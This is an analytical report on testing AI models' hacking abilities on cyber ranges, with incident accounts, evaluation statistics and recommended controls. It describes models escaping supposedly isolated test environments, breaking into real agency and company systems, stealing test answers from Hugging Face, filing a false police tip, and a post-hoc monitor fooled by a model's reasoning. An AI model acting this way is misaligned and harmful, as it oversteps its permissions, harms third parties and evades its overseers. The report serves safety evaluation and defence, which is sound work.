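Anthropic's October disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covered milder incidents and wasn't limited to hacking tests. It describes Claude using a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, and getting around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide; IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip.

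Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact, and that it had briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic has a strong interest in measuring its models accurately, but it decided that, at least for now, the realism of live web access wasn't worth the risk.

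### Did the state body do better?

AISI and Irregular made similar mistakes. Both ran models with reduced safeguards on machines that could reach real systems, and neither had a monitor that would stop a run as soon as the model went out of bounds. In both cases, some models also had tasks they couldn't complete as intended, and looked for solutions elsewhere.

AISI noticed its problem much sooner than Anthropic did. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on 28 July, at most three days after the first unauthorised action, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Anthropic found the problems in Irregular's tests only because OpenAI's disclosure of a separate incident prompted it to search 141,006 old runs. That search missed a case from January that Anthropic didn't find until August. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins.

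The consequences were also worse in Irregular's tests, where models took real data and logins. Supporters of state ranges could fairly cite both differences. But AISI caught the problem with ordinary monitoring of outgoing traffic, which any firm can buy, and the attack on the software project failed because a member of the public was careful. AISI had also left the connection open on purpose.

Unauthorised actions occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006. These raw rates don't help with the comparison because all of AISI's runs had internet access, and many of Anthropic's may have had no working connection.

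### Would a sealed building have helped?

A physically isolated facility has no cable or radio link to the outside, so nobody can connect it by choosing the wrong setting. Such a facility would almost certainly have prevented all of these incidents. Isolation by software is weaker. In July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a test environment that OpenAI described as "highly isolated". The environment's only permitted route out was a service for installing software packages. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to take the answers to the test.

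Physical isolation doesn't require classification. A company can disconnect a rack of servers from outside networks, and a secret test on a connected machine is no safer than a public one. Getting the model inside is harder. Unless the developer installs it there, the evaluator needs at least one outside connection to reach the model. A state may have an advantage here, since a developer might entrust a copy of its model to a guarded government site but not to a small firm. However, the developer could also build its own isolated facility and invite the evaluator in, and anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model offline.

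Running the range in a classified building also has a drawback. If the range shares equipment with secret systems, a model that escapes could reach those systems instead of a stranger's website.

Sealing the range also makes it less realistic. The model can't use live cloud services or see newly published flaws and fixes. It also can't attack through a real supplier, though testers should never want it to. Builders can replace some of this with imitation websites and local copies of manuals and software packages, but someone has to bring in updates by hand.

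Losing internet access matters less for the strongest models. Both Astra models took over AISI's Zero Energy range without it, so a buyer can run the test offline first. If the model succeeds, repeating the test with internet access would add little evidence that it can break in. If it fails, the buyer can decide whether a connected test is worth the extra risk and supervision.

### Checks to require before the first run

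The evaluator should justify any internet access in writing, saying what the model needs and why a local copy won't do. AISI now requires testers to justify access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets a similar rule for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the only outside connection is to the model, and the evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. Verification matters as much as the rule, because Irregular's clients thought its machines were already sealed. Someone should try to reach an outside website from every machine the model might take over. Anthropic also asks evaluators to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision.

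The prompt should state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake. A description such as "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and would give the model a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation.

A monitor should follow each run as it happens and be able to end it. Checking a sample of transcripts afterwards isn't enough. Someone who read a random 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six bad ones (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06). The monitor should also watch network traffic, not just the model's stated reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read transcripts after a run, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 upload because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors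 reliably caught such behaviour.

Buyers should monitor newer models too, because they aren't always safer. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. But AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

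Before the runs start, the evaluator should also confirm that the model can complete the task within the rules. On a range with a planted route, a person or a script can check this by following the route from start to finish. A network like Zero Energy has no planted route, so a solution may not exist. The evaluator can still check that the target is switched on and that the prompt is correct. Such a network also needs stricter isolation, because a model that runs out of permitted options may try forbidden ones.

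Fictional companies need names that can't lead to real companies. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has reserved endings such as ".test" and ".example" that nobody can register as ordinary web addresses, but these endings may reveal to the model that it is in a test. The evaluator can instead register an ordinary-looking address, which is more realistic, and keep control of it for as long as anyone uses the range. Email addresses and software packages should get the same care, since the malicious software that Mythos 5 uploaded took its name from a document in the fictional network.

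The evaluator should rehearse a stop procedure that names a person who can end every run at once without asking the client. Some stops have to be automatic, because a model that makes two requests a second can make 7,200 in an hour. The model also needs a way to give up. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after it had been unable to abort its task. After a stop, someone has to preserve the logs and contact the owners of any affected systems. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July, but it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations when it published its account on 30 July.

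## Reading the result: what each kind of environment can and cannot establish

A test that stays inside its network produces logs and a score, such as three successes in ten runs, and the buyer has to work out what that score implies about untested networks. A genuine success proves that the model can compromise the test network under those conditions. The model may fail for reasons that have little to do with hacking skill, so a failure doesn't prove that it can't.

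### What a success establishes

Stated with its conditions, the Zero Energy result is that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a small on-premises Windows network when its safeguards are off, a misconfigured router lets it reach internal services from outside, and nobody responds to alarms. Zorz points out that the objective was also narrow, since the model only had to recover one administrator's password secret. A spy would still have to find the valuable research, copy it out and perhaps stay hidden for months. Controlling the machines would make those steps easier, but the test didn't include them.

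A success on a well-defended network usually carries over to weaker ones, since an attack that works on a patched server should also work on an unpatched one. There are exceptions, such as an attack that relies on Microsoft's central directory, which won't work against a firm that doesn't use it. A success on a weak network is little evidence that the attacker would succeed on a stronger one.

Someone also has to check that a reported success really happened. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten human professionals look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own multi-agent system, once reported that default passwords had let it in, when the server had sent it back to the login page. Overall, 18% of its reports were invalid in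 one configuration and 45% in another. Testers can avoid most of this problem by hiding a string that the model can get only by succeeding.

### Why failures are harder to read

The model may have run out of tokens. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more. Some agents also stop too soon. In the university study, OpenAI's Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and another system, CyAgent, in just under two hours, while the researchers asked the human testers to work for at least ten hours. The agents' low scores are partly a result of stopping so early.

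The result also depends on the software around the model. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in several systems and scored each one on the difficulty and severity of the weaknesses it reported. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. It outscored five of the ten professionals in ARTEMIS but scored below all ten in CyAgent. These were single trials, so luck may explain some of the gap, but a buyer who saw only the CyAgent result would have badly underrated the model.

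An evaluator who records a refusal as a zero is measuring the model's safeguards rather than its capability. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, refused the university task outright, but ARTEMIS used the same model for its sub-agents in one configuration and met no refusals. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports a similar case at Booz Allen Hamilton, where one model declined a task because it had no credentials, and a version of it tuned for cyber work carried out the identical task.

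A model that gets stuck at an early stage can't show what it would do at later ones. Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower, so its OT skill wasn't measured. Suppose a model gets through the office part in 5% of runs and, once past it, beats the control system 90% of the time. It has about a 63% chance of failing ten runs in a row (0.955¹⁰ ≈ 0.63). A model that gets through the office part 90% of the time but then beats the control system only 5% of the time has the same chance, although a power company should worry about the two models for different reasons. The evaluator can tell them apart by starting some runs inside the control network.

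Giving a model hints can also show where it is failing. Lin and colleagues took four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail. It found each of them at least once. They concluded that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting it. A model with that problem could become much more dangerous when used by someone who can tell it where to look.

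A failure becomes better evidence as the evaluator rules out these explanations. The logs should show that the model didn't refuse, that it had working tools, and that its progress levelled off well before the token limit. It also helps if someone else has succeeded on the same network. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, the network might have had no way in. The two Astra models later succeeded, which ruled out that explanation and made Sol's failure stronger evidence about its ability.

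### Three out of ten and twelve out of twelve

Even a fair test with no faults leaves uncertainty about a model's true success rate, because the same model can succeed in one run and fail in the next. For three successes in ten runs, the exact 95% interval (the Clopper–Pearson method) runs from about 7% to 65%, and any true rate in that range is reasonably compatible with the result. A model with a true rate of 7% would get three or more successes only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer about as rarely.

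If a model succeeds in all 12 of its runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 74% (the rate p at which p¹² = 0.025) to 100%. If it fails all ten of its runs, the interval is 0% to 31%, so "the model could not complete the range" may describe a model that would succeed nearly one time in three.

| Result | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
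| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |

The earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and the later version in 6 of 10, but the intervals for these scores overlap a lot. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would still differ by at least three runs about a quarter of the time. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, which makes a real improvement more likely, but ten runs each are too few to show that the success rate doubled.

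The low end of an interval can still be alarming. An attacker whose model succeeds 7% of the time has about a 97% chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries. Those 50 tries would cost about $4,250 at Claude Opus 4.6's price of roughly $85 a run. Real tries wouldn't be independent, since a firm that notices the first few may change its passwords, which is another reason to include defenders in the test.

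Evaluators should publish uncertainty intervals, or at least the number of runs so that readers can calculate them. NIST put 95% error bars on CAISI's results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also called the results preliminary and the set of benchmarks small. The way the model was hosted limited which cyber tests CAISI and AISI ran.

### More runs can't replace more networks

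All these intervals describe one network, so they account for chance variation between runs but not for how much the results might differ on another network.

Suppose a model can always break into half of all mid-sized firms' networks and never into the other half, so its average success rate is 50%. Testing it 12 times on one network will produce either 12 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100%, or none, with an interval of 0% to 26%. Neither interval includes 50%, and a thousand more runs on that network would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. Testing it once on each of 12 networks would produce about 6 successes, with an interval of 21% to 79%, which is wide but includes 50%.

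Real differences between networks are less extreme, and a formula covers the general case. If an evaluator does n runs on each of k networks, the standard error of the average success rate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is

√(V/k + W/(kn)),

where V is the variance in success rates between networks and W is the average variance between runs on the same network. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose that networks' success rates average 50% and typically differ from that by 30 percentage points, so V = 0.09 and W = 0.16. Twelve runs on one network leave a standard error of 32 points. A thousand runs on it leave 30 points. Twelve runs spread over 12 networks bring it down to 14.

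The assumed spread is invented, but public results suggest that the real one is large. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt with recent flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that relays OpenAI's figures. It scored 42.4% on a related test, ExploitGym. Only the targets differed. Some of the drop may come from Astra having seen the original material in training, but that is also a difference between targets, and Astra would not have seen a buyer's own network in training either.

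This affects the most serious claims people make from these tests. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is to develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Zero Energy is a single simulated network. AISI could reasonably say that its results supported the rating, especially as the threshold has a second route that concerns new attack strategies, but 12 successes on one network can't establish that a model can exploit "many" systems. Irregular's 226 challenges are more varied, though most of them are single products. OpenAI's first announcement about Astra was sensibly cautious. The company said that it could not rule out Critical capability, which takes much less evidence than proving it.

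Networks are far more expensive than runs, so few buyers will pay for 12 networks. In the example above, four networks with three runs each would give a standard error of 19 points, which is much better than putting all 12 runs on one network. A builder can also make cheap variants of a network by moving the valuable data, changing the separation between departments or replacing the planted weaknesses. But variants of one design reflect the same builder's habits, so a dozen of them provide less evidence than a dozen unrelated networks.

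### Evidence from real systems

Some testers have avoided the question of realism by testing models on real systems or close copies of them. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how models searched a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. The imagined attacker had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and was trying to reach other researchers' data or steal logins.

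AISI tried three methods. A coding agent that read the platform's source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many turned out to be minor, impossible to exploit or already dealt with elsewhere, and sorting them took experienced engineers a lot of time. An agent working alone in the running copy did better, as did a security researcher who steered a model and approved each action. Both found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work. The attack needed five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

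The copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing, but a more advanced one detected some of the activity, such as repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. This is better evidence about detection than most ranges provide, because AISI had chosen those systems to protect itself rather than to make a good test. The evidence is still limited because the copy had no real users whose activity could hide an intruder.

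The British government's trial of June 2026 tested something different. Officials and specialists from AISI and the NCSC met weekly and used frontier models to scan public code written by government departments. The UK government reports 407 findings across nine organisations, at a cost of £13,000 in tokens. In one case, an outsider could run commands on the machine that processed comments on proposed code changes by posting a specially structured comment. Departments have fixed all the critical weaknesses.

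The trial shows that models can find real flaws in real government software. It doesn't show that a model could break into a ministry's systems, because the teams scanned code and people checked the findings. Some of the 407 findings were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had other protections against. Since the code was public, a private firm could have scanned it too. The next phase will cover closed code, which outsiders would need the government's permission to scan.

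The university network studied by Lin and colleagues was a running system with real users, so it comes closer to an intrusion test. It also had clutter that Zero Energy lacked. One old server's management page used encryption so outdated that modern browsers wouldn't open it, and the human testers gave up. ARTEMIS, which works from a command line, set its tool to ignore the problem and got in. However, 80% of the human testers found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS missed because it couldn't use such pages. Leaving both machines out of a built network would have removed a success and a failure that reveal a lot about the agent.

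Tests on real systems also have drawbacks. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and the university's IT staff knew about the study and approved actions that their defences would normally have blocked. The study therefore cannot show whether ARTEMIS could avoid getting caught. The university also fixed the weaknesses, so nobody can repeat the test on the same network.

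Actual attacks provide a rougher check. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, but its release caused no catastrophe. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, because the public version had safeguards and criminals need time to adopt new tools. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none of the weaknesses involved were new. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that reached real systems during tests that summer also mostly used basic means, such as exposed logins. So a range full of reused passwords may be a fair imitation of many victims' networks, even though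 it looks crude beside Zero Energy.

### Running the same model on a copy and on the original

The most direct way to measure fidelity would be to run the same model on a replica and on the network it copies, with the same starting point and token budget, and compare the results. No public study seems to have done this, though companies or agencies may have done it privately. AISI reported that the findings from its staging copy applied equally to the real platform, but it didn't report running the models there. Lin and colleagues list runnable replicas of real environments as future work.

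They also ran GPT-5 on Cybench, a collection of CTFs, where it solved 48.6% of the challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as CyAgent. This large difference didn't show up on the CTFs, probably because short exercises give an agent little to plan or keep track of. AISI found something similar with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only like the older Opus 4.5 on ranges.

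Incalmo, a software layer, is a more worrying case for range builders. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained at least one critical item in 37 of the 40 networks that Incalmo's own designers built. On the university network, Incalmo with GPT-5 stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. One would expect this difference if Incalmo had become too well suited to the networks its designers had in mind, but the comparison doesn't measure fidelity because the models and the networks both differed.

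In Booz Allen Hamilton's tests, too, a high score on a planted flaw did not predict success on a real one. The Next Web reports that every model tested scored near the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. However, the two flaws may simply have differed in difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra has since found unknown flaws in real products.

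Properly comparing a copy with the original network would take more runs than most evaluators do. If a model succeeds 60% of the time on the copy and 30% on the original, an evaluator needs about 42 runs on each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A working hospital would not let a model attack it 42 times, and it should fix the first flaw it learns about, which would change the network for later runs.

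Checking the routes would take much less work than checking the success rates. When a model finds a way through the copy, an engineer can test each step on the original, carefully and only once. If a step fails there, the copy is too easy at that point. The engineer can then check whether the copy has the weaknesses that earlier security tests found in the original. Any missing weakness is a route the model had no chance to find. This would show the builder what to change, though it wouldn't produce a single fidelity score.

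AISI has tightened its controls on internet access, so a later model may do worse than an earlier one on the same range only because it can't go online.

### Which environment supports which claim

The table covers only successes. "Yes" means that a success in that environment would be good evidence for the claim, at least for targets like the one tested. A "joint state range" is a range that a state body and a private firm build together, such as AISI's. The live system belongs to an owner who has agreed to the test.

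| Environment | Finds flaws | Chains steps | Evades defenders | Causes physical effects | Threatens a named secret system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF | Yes. Most exercises consist of finding and using a flaw. | No. One or a few machines leave little to connect. | Partly. An exercise can include one detection tool, but not a team. | No. At most, the model sends a command to an imitation controller. | No. The exercise copies nothing about that system. |
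| Open range | Partly. The model may remember the published flaws. | Yes, if the builder has changed the published route. | Partly. Developers can study the published defences in advance. | Partly. A public factory simulation can show rough effects. | No. Publishing a faithful copy would reveal the secret. |
| Commercial range | Yes. The builder can keep the flaws private. | Yes. Connected machines are the main thing the buyer pays for. | Yes, if the price includes people or software that respond. | Partly. Real controllers help, but the process is usually a calculation. | No. The firm can't lawfully use the plans without a state's permission. |
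| Joint state range | Yes. Zero Energy had no planted route to follow. | Yes. The Last Ones needs 32 steps. | No, so far. Nobody responds to alarms on AISI's published ranges. | Partly. Cooling Tower simulates a control system. | No. The published ranges imitate invented organisations. |
| Infrastructure replica | Yes, including firmware flaws if the controllers are the right version. | Yes, if an office network stands in front of the plant. | Partly. Few replicas come with the operator's own security staff. | Yes. Real pumps or breakers can visibly fail. | No, unless the replica copies a secret site. |
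| Classified network | Yes. The software and its settings are the real ones or close copies. | Yes. The model has to cross the real boundaries between systems. | Yes, if the usual defenders take part without warning. | Partly. The network must control equipment that testers may damage. | Yes. The test uses the system itself or its plans. |
| Live system under permission | Yes. Nobody put the flaws there for the test. | Yes, if the owner lets the model continue after its first success. | Yes, if the defenders don't know about the test. | No, in practice. Hardly any owner will risk the equipment. | Only if the system is the secret one and the state agrees. |

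Only a state can fill, or authorise someone else to fill, the five cells in the classified row and the last cell in the live row. For four of those six cells, another environment in the table has a "Yes" for the same claim, so a buyer who wants to know whether a model can chain steps or evade defenders in general gains little from using a secret network. The other two cells are both in the last column, where no private substitute exists.

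Physical effects are a borderline case. A private laboratory can install a real controller and pump, so infrastructure replicas in general aren't limited to governments. If the claim concerns blowing up full-size equipment on a working grid, the buyer will probably turn to a government laboratory such as Idaho's.

The column on evading defenders has a different problem, which is that there is little public evidence, even though private firms and AISI could both fill several of its cells. On Irregular's short exercises, GPT-6 Astra evaded detection about half the time. Zero Energy had nobody watching, and the university's staff let the agents proceed. A buyer who can pay for only one new test would learn more by having a competent security team defend an ordinary office network, without telling the team when the attack will come, than by building a more faithful copy of a secret system.
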